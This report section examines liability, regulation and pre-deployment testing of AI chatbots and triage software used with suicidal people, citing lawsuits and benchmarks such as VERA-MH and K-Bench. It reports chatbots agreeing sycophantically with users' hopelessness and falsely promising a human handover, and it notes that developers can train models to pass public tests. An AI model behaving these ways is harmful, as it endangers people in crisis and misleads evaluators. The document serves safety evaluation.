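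The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, lists 46 reports about Tessa, including Editorialge's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Suspended for Harmful Advice* (2023), and four about Koko, including Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). These counts show that Tessa attracted more press attention, but they don't show which failure was more common or did more harm.

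Counting suicides among chatbot users would not show how often chatbots cause harm. Over half of American adults surveyed have used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and if they are as likely as other adults to have used a chatbot, about 25,000 of them will have done so even if chatbots have no effect on suicide. What ChatGPT wrote in the Rottenberg and Shamblin logs is troubling, but the two deaths alone would not show that it caused harm.

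Estimating a failure rate requires reviewing a sample of conversations chosen without regard to how they ended. The Veterans Crisis Line does this routinely. In September 2023, its monitors judged that counselors had not properly explored suicidal plans and intent in about 20% of the conversations they reviewed, according to GAO. This was among the worst results on the line's 48 standards. Although the figure doesn't measure what happened to the veterans, it is a far better guide to how often counselors miss this step than one death among roughly 3.8 million contacts in four years. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is the audit of real conversations with Ash.

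## Liability and regulation

When someone dies after an automated system fails them, the family can sue. To win, the family has to show that somebody owed the person a legal duty, that the system made a mistake, and that the mistake caused the death. The main lawsuits are in American courts and rest mostly on state law, which varies.

### What a family has to prove

A negligence claim has four parts:

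- Duty: the defendant had to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm.
- Breach: the defendant did not take that care.
- Causation: the lack of care led to the harm.
- Damage: the harm is of a kind that the law compensates.

A duty of care is hard to establish because American law does not generally require anyone to rescue a stranger. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that AI systems are not bound by the enforceable duty of care that clinicians accept. Families therefore tend to sue over the product's design, because a manufacturer owes its customers a reasonably safe product even if it never promised to look after them.

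To prove breach, Adam Raine's parents need a standard that OpenAI fell below. They allege that the company had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they can prove this, it would suggest that a safeguard was readily available. They also claim strict product liability, which requires a defect rather than carelessness. In California a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits.

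OpenAI mainly disputes causation. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot of suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Neither point settles the matter, because California's test is whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and a death can have several such factors. A chatbot that repeatedly recommends help can still make things worse in other messages.

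After a death, the parties seldom dispute that damage occurred. A wrongful death claim covers the family's own losses, and a survival claim covers what the person could have claimed if they had lived.

### Does suicide break the chain of causation?

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal link between another party's earlier negligence and the death. This rule has two long-standing exceptions. One applies to hospitals, jails and others whose job includes preventing suicide. The other applies when the defendant's negligence caused a mental condition that produced an uncontrollable impulse. A California appeals court set out this second exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960).

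A family suing a chatbot company could argue that months of agreement from the chatbot produced such a condition. That will be hard to prove if the person was already ill. A better argument may be that suicide was the danger the safeguards were meant to prevent. A company that runs a classifier for suicide risk can hardly say that it did not foresee suicide among its users, although foreseeing the danger does not prove that the company caused a particular death.

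Some families go further, alleging manslaughter and "deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide" in their latest suits, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), a firm that represents several of them. Deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide is a crime in California. It is hard to prove that the aid or encouragement was deliberate, because a message written by a language model is poor evidence of what anyone at the company intended.

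### Product or speech

The best-known ruling on this comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, filed in October 2024. Character.AI asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. In arguments quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of legal slides, the company compared the suit to failed ones over music, films and video games, and said that product liability law does not cover a service or "intangible content and ideas".

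Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM" are speech (Brittain, 2025). She allowed claims including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)). The app counted as a product if the defect was in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions within it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*.

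At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find the app was defective or that it caused Setzer's death. Other courts need not follow the ruling. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service.

Design and expression are easy to separate in some cases. If an app lets a 14-year-old sign up without checking their age, or falsely says a human is involved, a jury can judge the design without weighing any idea. A single sentence agreeing that life is hopeless looks more like expression. Sycophancy is harder to place because it results from training but appears only in words. The lawyers who asked for the ChatGPT suits to go before one judge listed heightened sycophancy as a feature of the product, along with persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and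 constant availability. Their petition is attached to the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

### Section 230

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. As a result, people harmed by a post on a social network usually cannot sue the network over what the post says.

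A chatbot's reply is different because the company's own model generates it. Under Section 230, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it, so a company's possible defense that its model only reworks what users and websites supplied looks weak. Character.AI did not make Section 230 one of its core arguments in *Garcia*, and no court appears to have ruled yet on whether the statute covers a chatbot's replies to a suicidal user.

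California judges have also limited the Section 230 defense in cases where people wrote the content. In November 2025, one judge refused to end claims that social media apps harm young users' mental health (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025). Three months later, another took a similar view of TikTok's allegedly addictive features in a tentative ruling (Bloomberg Law, *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026). If design claims can survive the defense in these cases, they should survive it more easily against chatbots.

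### Where the cases stand

Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over harm to teenagers, according to AI Productivity, so no jury will decide whether the company caused Setzer's death. The settlement also sets no precedent. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reported that the company entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October and began looking for a buyer under court supervision. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and anyone with an unresolved claim may have to share the sale proceeds with other creditors. Google, which rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal, is still solvent. Conway had refused to rule out that Google could be liable for aiding Character.AI, and that part of the ruling may now matter most to other families.

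*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, is still at an early stage, with apparently no ruling on the merits and no public trial date. On February 3, 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy ordered that a single judge hear it and 11 other suits, including the one by Zane Shamblin's parents. OpenAI supported this and Adam Raine's father opposed it. The order also paused any challenge to the complaints until that judge was in place. By late July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible was still an open question on December 1, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

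A separate federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Soelberg's estate blames ChatGPT for his suicide, while his mother's estate is suing in state court over her death. In a purely procedural ruling in April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case, citing "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

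Other plaintiffs say OpenAI should have protected people who never used ChatGPT. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven suits in April 2026 alleging that the company negligently failed to report the shooter to the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI is asking a Florida court to dismiss a similar case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it had no way of knowing about the plan and that the law did not require it to alert anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

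In April 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked for about three weeks to protect his ex-girlfriend, who said the chatbot was feeding his delusions about her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order was an emergency measure, not a finding that OpenAI owed her a duty.

### Therapists and crisis lines

The duty to warn began as a duty of therapists. In 1969 a student told his psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realizes, or should realize, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. California has since limited the duty to serious threats against reasonably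 identifiable victims. A therapist can meet it by making reasonable efforts to warn the victim and the police.

The *Tarasoff* duty depends on the relationship between therapist and patient, and no court appears to have found an equivalent relationship between a chatbot company and its users. The nearest equivalent is a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the company had singled out the account and considered calling the police. But if a duty arose only once staff had read a conversation, a company could avoid it by reading fewer conversations.

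The rule is also limited to danger to others and does not cover suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn the parents of a suicidal patient. A therapist who handles a suicidal patient carelessly can still be liable for malpractice.

A crisis line usually has no patient in that sense, but it has offered to help. In most states, someone who undertakes to protect another person must use reasonable care, and is liable if their carelessness increases the risk of harm or if the person relied on them and was harmed as a result. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counselors who were not licensed therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal man to professionals. A volunteer-run line would cite that case, and the family could answer that a crisis line exists to prevent suicide.

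Legislatures have protected many of the people who answer crisis lines from some liability. The federal Volunteer Protection Act shields nonprofit volunteers from liability for ordinary negligence but not gross negligence, and it does not shield the nonprofit itself. Some states add protection for 988. Washington's law, for instance, covers good-faith decisions by crisis line staff about dispatch. Lawmakers wrote these rules with human judgment in mind, and it is unclear how far the rules would cover a decision that staff left to a program.

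### A missed texter

Suppose Leo, who is 24, texts a nonprofit crisis line in California at 1 a.m. He writes that he is tired and that his brother has taken his dog. The line's triage program, bought from a vendor, does not flag him. Only one counselor is on duty, as in the earlier queue example, so unflagged texters wait an average of 202 minutes and flagged texters wait 20. Leo gives up after two hours.

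Leo's brother calls 911. A police negotiator talks to him through a door, using an AI summary of the brother's call that omits a past suicide attempt. Leo dies before morning. He had seen his therapist the previous day.

The crisis line invited Leo to write, and he may have waited for it instead of calling a friend. But whether the program increased his risk depends on what the court compares his wait with. If the line had no program and answered in order of arrival, he would have faced a wait of about 180 minutes and would probably have left anyway, so by that comparison the program did not increase his risk. The family would do better to argue that the line ran the program carelessly, for example by never checking on people who had waited more than an hour.

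They would then have to show that a prompt answer would more likely than not have saved him. If experts put the chance at 40%, the claim fails. Some states let families recover for a lost chance of survival, which here could mean 40% of the damages, but a California appeals court rejected that approach in a 1991 medical case. Research on crisis lines is little help in estimating the chance, because no study has established how often answering a text prevents a death.

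**The counselor** never saw Leo's messages and did nothing careless. If the counselor was a volunteer, the federal Act would probably block a negligence claim anyway.

**The vendor** never dealt with Leo, but the family could claim that the program was a defective product, if the court accepts that it is a product, or argue that the vendor had undertaken a safety task on the line's behalf. The miss alone proves little, because a program with 87% sensitivity misses 39 of every 300 high-risk people when it is working as designed. The family's case would be stronger if the vendor knew that the program missed indirect hints and had not told the line, or if rescoring Leo after each new message would have flagged him. The contract between the vendor and the line may determine which of them finally pays, but it does not normally stop the family from suing, because they never signed it.

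**The therapist** had no *Tarasoff* duty because Leo had not threatened anyone else. The family would need to show that a competent therapist would have acted differently the day before, and the triage program is irrelevant to that question.

**The police** are well protected from liability. In *Adams v. City of Fremont* (1998), a California appeals court held that officers had no duty to prevent an armed man's suicide during a standoff, and overturned a jury's verdict for his family. The state's Supreme Court was stricter about shootings in *Hayes v. County of San Diego* (2013), holding that officers' tactics beforehand can count as negligence if they then use deadly force. The faulty summary would therefore matter much more if it had wrongly reported a weapon and an officer had shot Leo. A federal civil rights claim would also be difficult, because the Constitution does not generally require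 police to protect people from harm that the state did not cause.

Leo's family could easily recover nothing, even though two programs failed him in one night. Their best chance is probably a claim against the vendor or the crisis line, which would depend on internal records such as test results and counts of missed texters. The family would normally get those records only if the case survived an early motion to dismiss.

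### State laws on chatbots

Lawsuits come after a death, whereas several states now require precautions in advance:

| Law | What it covers | What it requires | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots | A published protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service; reminders for minors to take breaks; annual reports from July 2027 | Anyone a violation injures can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
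| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | AI companions | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service; reminders at least every three hours that the companion is not human | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025 | Therapy | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI conduct it | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation |

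Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws of their own in 2026.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Bots used only for customer service are exempt. A general assistant such as ChatGPT arguably fits the definition, given how people use it, but its maker could dispute that. A crisis line's triage program does not fit the definition because it does not converse with users.

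The annual reports must include the number of crisis referrals the chatbot made. That number does not measure how many people at risk the chatbot missed, and a company could raise it by showing a crisis banner to users who show little sign of risk. The right to sue may have more effect than the reporting requirement. A violation could also help a family prove breach in an ordinary negligence case.

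The Illinois law could unintentionally apply to some crisis lines. It exempts peer support, so a line staffed by volunteers is probably exempt. But it forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". If a court treated the work of licensed clinicians on a crisis line as therapy, using a program to rank texters by suicide risk might be illegal, even if a person answers every message.

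### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. ChatGPT can therefore talk to suicidal people without FDA review, even if it talks to far more of them than any therapy app does, as long as OpenAI does not market it as treatment.

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not yet authorized any. The committee considered what evidence and monitoring a series of hypothetical products would need, beginning with a prescription chatbot for adults with depression. Its advice does not bind the FDA. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions, but neither document sets specific rules for chatbots that talk to people in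 crisis.

### Is a crisis line an emergency service in EU law?

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. One entry covers systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls", set priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical aid, or triage emergency patients.

A program that ranks calls to 112, Europe's emergency number, is plainly on the list. It is less clear whether a crisis line's program is, because many texters are not in an emergency and moving someone up a queue does not dispatch help. But the program exists to identify the texters who are in an emergency, and a late reply can do the same harm as a late ambulance. A program is most likely to qualify if the line is part of a health service or uses the score to decide on dispatch. A purely volunteer listening service has the best argument that its program does not qualify.

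The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Scoring a person's suicide risk from their messages is very likely profiling, so triage software that does this is unlikely to be exempt. Software that judges a hostage-taker's emotions from his voice is listed separately, under emotion recognition.

Vendors of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. An amendment has postponed these duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, a European crisis line that buys a triage program has to ask the vendor for these measures itself. EU data protection law already applies, and it treats what people write about their mental health as especially sensitive.

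## Tests a system should pass before use

Medical software is usually tested on old records before it is used with live patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review on choosing heart rhythm drugs, lists six stages: development on past data, tests at other sites and on later data, a silent trial, early live use, a randomized trial, and surveillance afterwards. No published standard appears to set out such a sequence for crisis lines or police negotiation. The table below adapts the medical sequence, and its last column separates existing guidance from inferences based on the evidence about crisis services.

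| Step | Stop if | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the role and the human comparison | Nobody can say who will act on the output, or how well staff do the job now | Existing guidance asks for the intended use and users; measuring staff first is an inference |
| 2. Test on past or scripted cases | The system misses more people at risk than the current method does | Existing practice in medicine; the stopping rule is an inference |
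| 3. Run multi-turn tests with clinicians and people who have been suicidal | A reply gives dangerous information or falsely promises a human | Existing instruments cover part of this; the stopping rule is an inference |
| 4. Hold a silent trial | Results on live contacts fall below the limit set in step 2 | Existing practice in medicine, without formal guidance; the stopping rule is an inference |
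| 5. Run a supervised pilot | Staff let serious errors through | Existing guidance covers reporting; the stopping rule is an inference |
| 6. Randomize or stagger the rollout | People do worse than under the human comparison | Existing guidance covers reporting; requiring a trial is an inference |
| Throughout: monitor and report incidents | A withdrawal trigger is met | Existing proposals for audits; the triggers are inferences |

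If a system fails a step, its developer can fix it and try again, but the retest should use new cases. A system adjusted to pass the cases it failed will pass them the second time, even if it would still fail similar ones.

Step 1 should compare the system with the human help people would otherwise get at that hour. In the afternoon, a trained counselor may answer within a minute, but at 3 a.m. people may wait two hours.

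### How many cases are enough

A triage program that flags all 300 high-risk people in a test could still miss people in use. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses among n people is (1 − m)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when m is about 3 ÷ n (the rule of three). A perfect result with 300 people is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1%.

At a base rate of 3%, a crisis line has to label about 10,000 contacts to find those 300 people:

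| High-risk people tested, with no misses | Miss rate could still be as high as | Contacts to label at a 3% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 500 |
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,300 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |

One person would need almost 1,700 hours to label 10,000 contacts at ten minutes each. Labeling only the flagged contacts would save most of that time but would find none of the program's misses, which are all among the unflagged contacts. In the earlier triage example, reading a random 1,000 of the 8,769 unflagged contacts would find only about four of the 39 high-risk people the program missed.

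A program that misses 39 of the 300 cases it should detect has a measured miss rate of 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 17%. A crisis line should compare that whole range with the miss rate of its current method before deciding that the program is better.

The uncertainty is much greater for smaller groups. If 5% of contacts are in Spanish and the base rate is the same, a test set of 10,000 will include about 15 high-risk Spanish speakers. Even if the program found all 15, it might be missing as many as 18% of such people. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 10,000 contacts in Spanish, which means collecting 200,000 contacts overall. The same applies to teenagers, veterans and any other group that may describe distress in its own way. Most single centers could never collect that many cases, so they would have to pool them. Until then, a crisis line should say which groups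 it has not tested adequately and have counselors check those groups' contacts themselves.

### Testing whole conversations

A system that holds conversations should be tested on whole conversations, not only on single messages. *MindEval* (2025), which tests models with simulated patients, found that the models tended to do worse in longer conversations and with patients who had severe symptoms. Lee and colleagues also found harms that build up over a conversation and that fixed test sets miss.

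VERA-MH, the suicide safety test that uses simulated users, rates a chatbot on five things: whether it detects possible risk, confirms the risk by asking, guides the person to human care, is supportive, and respects the limits of AI. According to Belli and colleagues, the language model acting as judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. For each of the five, it starts with the most serious failures and stops at the first one it finds, so developers learn what went wrong.

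VERA-MH's automated judge, which rates how chatbots respond to suicide risk, now agrees more closely with clinicians. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that the judge matched clinicians on only 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on what it was rating, though clinicians often disagreed with each other too. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports a later test in which clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with a revised rubric. Their agreement with each other was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, and the main judge scored 0.81 against their consensus.

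The four automated judges tested caught only 77% to 85% of the behavior that clinicians rated as having high potential for harm, a weakness not visible in the averages. A human should therefore still read a sample of a chatbot's conversations, even if it passes. The main judge also agreed with clinicians less closely on Gemini 3 (0.71) than on GPT-4o (0.92), so a judge that works well on one chatbot may need to be checked again for the next.

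The simulated users were another weak point. Clinicians rated how openly these users disclosed their feelings, and the ratings matched what the developers had instructed them to show only 36.5% of the time. A test may therefore include fewer guarded users than its developers think, and a chatbot is most likely to miss those users.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 simulated cases that include self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse as well as suicide. Conversations last up to 20 turns. The automated judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%.

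On the severity of suicide risk, pairs of clinicians agreed only 65.7% of the time, while the judge matched their consensus 77.5% of the time. The higher figure does not make the judge better than a clinician, because a consensus removes some of the individual quirks that lower agreement between two people. Percentage agreement also looks high when nearly every answer is the same. Models averaged 99.8 out of 100 on the part of the test called clinical judgment, so a judge that passed everything could also agree with clinicians almost every time.

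Vowels and colleagues found that their simulated patients resembled real users, but they compared them only in conversations without risk. The original studies had excluded people at risk, so nobody has checked whether the simulated suicidal users resemble real ones.

Clinicians may also disagree about what a good reply is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies on eight factors. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum, and was lowest for suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different priorities, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged, so averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them holds.

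VERA-MH's clinicians probably agreed more because its rubric covers specific behavior, such as whether the chatbot named a crisis service that is open at all hours. They also all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and trained on the rubric beforehand. Their agreement shows that people can apply the rubric consistently, but not that it measures the right things. In 27.5% of their disagreements, one clinician saw best practice where another saw high potential for harm. A developer should discuss every such case instead of letting the majority decide it.

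People who have been suicidal should rate the conversations too, and their ratings should count separately. They can judge better than clinicians whether a reply would have made them hide their feelings or leave. They should rate whole conversations rather than single turns, since even the clinicians who worked with Rein and colleagues could not reliably label individual turns.

### Silent trials

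In a silent trial, the system runs on live contacts but staff do not see its output. *The silent trial* describes a model that looked for blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick infant above a random healthy one, was 0.90 on past data but 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than chance. The new infants differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the developers dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

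A crisis line could have the same problem for equally ordinary reasons. For example, a new automated greeting could change what people write in their first messages.

The length of a silent trial depends on the size of the service. At its 2025 volume, Crisis Text Line gets 10,000 conversations in less than three days, though labeling them takes much longer. A center with 50 contacts a day would need 200 days to collect that many.

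Hiding the program's output from staff creates an ethical problem if it flags someone who is about to wait three hours. An independent reviewer could read the flags as they arrive, with authority to alert staff in an emergency. The crisis line would count each alert in the results. This safeguard is an inference. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health services monitor AI, cites work that found no formal guidance for silent trials in health care.

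### Supervised pilots

Next, a few trained staff use the system with real people while a supervisor watches. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out what such a study should report. The guideline, DECIDE-AI, drew on 151 experts from 18 countries and has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. It emphasizes safety and how people work with the software, which researchers often neglect before a large trial. It covers systems that support human decisions, so it fits triage and drafting tools better than a chatbot that answers alone.

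The most important test of a copilot is whether counselors catch its bad drafts. The crisis line can plant serious errors in drafts during practice conversations, never in real ones, and count how many the counselors send. By the rule of three, if counselors catch all 30 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Staff who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so they may miss more errors in real conversations.

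### Randomized trials

Only a trial with a comparison group can show whether people do better. Suppose that 5% of a high-risk group would attempt suicide within a year, and a system might lower this to 4%. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The formula gives about 6,700 people per group. If researchers lost touch with 17% of them, as happened with the young callers in the Chinese study, they would have to enroll about 8,100 per group.

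Deaths are much rarer than attempts, so a trial would need about 70,000 people per group to detect a fall from 0.5% to 0.4%, the same relative improvement. No single crisis line is likely to run such a trial. Measuring the effect on attempts separately in each of five language groups would take about 67,000 people in total.

Trials that measure what people do next are more realistic. A trial needs about 1,200 people per group to detect a rise in crisis service use as large as the one in the Koko trial, which was about four percentage points among everyone flagged. But these trials don't measure survival, so services should also pool their data and track deaths over several years.

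Everyone at a center may have to switch to the system at the same time, because colleagues share queues and habits. Outcomes at one center also tend to be alike, as do those of conversations handled by one counselor. With 200 people per center and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, a simple comparison of centers would need three times as many people as if the outcomes were independent. That would take about 100 centers per group, or nearly the whole 988 network across both groups. Staggering the rollout in random order, as the ASIST trial did, can reduce the number of centers needed because each one supplies data both before and after it switches.

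*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items to the standard checklist for trial reports. Under this extension, called CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the software they used, how its output affected decisions, and what errors it made. The extension does not cover systems that keep learning during use.

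*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials and found that the typical one met 90% of the items on the reporting checklist. The software version was among the items often missing. Without it, a crisis line cannot tell whether the system it is buying is the one researchers tested. Only three of 52 journals endorsed or required the checklist.

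Trials also have to test for harm. None of the six trials in *Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention* reported harm from AI, but this is weak evidence that AI is safe, because software affected what people saw in only two of them, the Koko and 113 trials.

### What each role needs

The steps differ by role, and this allocation is an inference:

| Role | Past or scripted cases | Multi-turn tests | Silent trial | Supervised pilot | Randomized or staggered rollout |
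|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Yes | If it rescores people as they write | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting | Yes | Yes, with counselors using the drafts | Yes, one reply at a time | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with trainees | Yes, judged on real conversations |
| Direct chat | Yes | Yes | Only for its risk detector | Yes, with a counselor watching | Yes |
| Negotiation support | Yes, from recorded incidents | Yes, in exercises | Yes | Yes, for notes and summaries only | Yes, but only nationally |

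A silent trial cannot fully test a chatbot, because the person never sees its replies and so cannot react to them. The same limit applies to a copilot. Clinicians can compare each hidden draft with what the counselor sent, but they cannot see how the person would have responded to the draft.

Negotiation support is the hardest to test, because injuries and suicides during negotiations are rare. Until there is a national trial, police should use it only for tasks where an officer can check the output against a recording.

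### What existing instruments can and cannot show

In *Mindbench.ai*, Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues (2025) count at least 60 published frameworks for evaluating or regulating AI. Their platform, built with the National Alliance on Mental Illness, profiles a tool's privacy, technical features and conversational style using yes-or-no and numerical questions. To test crisis skills, it has a model rate possible replies to a client and compares the ratings with those of experts. In one example, the client has thoughts too terrible to tell anybody. Experts rated a reply citing the helper's professional training at −2.14 and a reply putting the client's fear into words at +2.14.

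That format is cheap and repeatable, but it only tests whether a model can recognize a good reply, not write one. The project is still active and in November published *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health interventions that chatbots recommend.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine a whole company, including by reading private records and interviewing staff. The paper lists facilitation of self-harm among the risks and defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The top two are not yet feasible.

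| Instrument | What it measures | Who scores it | Automated judge's agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Safety in simulated conversations about suicide | A language model | 0.81, compared with 0.77 between clinicians |
| K-Bench | Responses to suicide risk and three other dangers | A language model | 94.2% of items, compared with 89.4% between clinicians |
| MindBench.ai | Privacy, features, style and recognition of good replies | Reviewers, and comparison with experts' ratings | No judge needed for the expert-rated replies |
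| DECIDE-AI | How fully a study reports early live use | Researchers and their readers | Not applicable |
| CONSORT-AI | How fully a report describes a randomized trial | Researchers and their readers | Not applicable |
| Frontier AI Auditing | A company's safety claims and practices | Independent auditors | Not applicable |

The two agreement figures are on different scales, so they do not show that K-Bench has the better judge. None of the six instruments certifies that a system is safe for people in crisis. For example, a trial can meet every item in CONSORT-AI even if it finds that the system did harm.

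VERA-MH's code and cases are public, so anyone can check them, but a company can also train its model to pass the test. Vowels and colleagues keep their test materials private to prevent this, so outsiders can't check them. A crisis line could use a public test and add some private cases of its own.

In March 2026, the Partnership on AI brought more than 50 people together at OpenAI's offices in New York, including staff from AI companies, clinicians and people who had been suicidal. Saltz and Leibowicz report broad agreement that it is not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics. Participants also raised the idea of a trusted third party that would hold sensitive conversations and share them with researchers. A workshop is weaker evidence than a study, and this one's rules kept individual views anonymous. Still, a company that took part would find it hard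 to argue later that its own scores are sufficient.

### Handover drills and outages

A chatbot can pass VERA-MH even if its transfer button does not work, because the test covers only the chatbot's text. The transfer itself has to be tested with drills, in which testers play users who ask for a human at different hours, including the middle of the night. They record whether a counselor arrived, how long it took, whether the summary was accurate, and whether the system claimed that help was coming when it wasn't. The receiving crisis line should agree to the drills and staff a separate test queue, so that no real caller waits because of them.

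Teams should also switch the system off on purpose. A triage program that fails should leave the queue in order of arrival and mark people as unscored, because a default score of zero would send them to the back. A chatbot whose risk detector stops working should show crisis line numbers to every user. Counselors who use a copilot should work some shifts without it, which also keeps them in practice. The case for these drills is inferred from past failures, including the false handovers in Zane Shamblin's chats and the Indian copilot's blank replies.

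### After an update

Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and treat it as expired when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident should lead to a new review.

A crisis service should repeat steps 2 and 3 whenever the model, its instructions or its safety filter changes. Vowels and colleagues found that adding therapeutic instructions improved some models and not others, so results for one setup may not apply to another. Newer versions can also be worse, as GPT-5.1 was on high-risk questions. For a larger change, the service can run the new version silently alongside the old one and compare them on the same contacts. Its contract should forbid the vendor from changing anything without notice. Such a clause might have prevented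 the failure of Tessa.

### When to withdraw a system

A service should decide what would make it withdraw a system before launch, before anyone has a stake in keeping it. Some triggers should need only one event, such as a false promise of a human or a reply that gives information about suicide methods. Others depend on rates. Suppose a program normally misses 13% of high-risk people, and auditors identify 100 high-risk people each month. A trigger set at 21 or more misses a month would be reached by chance in only about 2% of months.

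Over a year, though, the chance of at least one such false alarm is nearly one in five. A month with 21 misses should therefore lead to an immediate review, and a second such month soon afterwards should lead to the system's withdrawal. At a 3% base rate, a center would have to audit about 3,300 contacts a month to find 100 high-risk people. A small center would have to rely more on incident reports, which should include near misses that a counselor caught.

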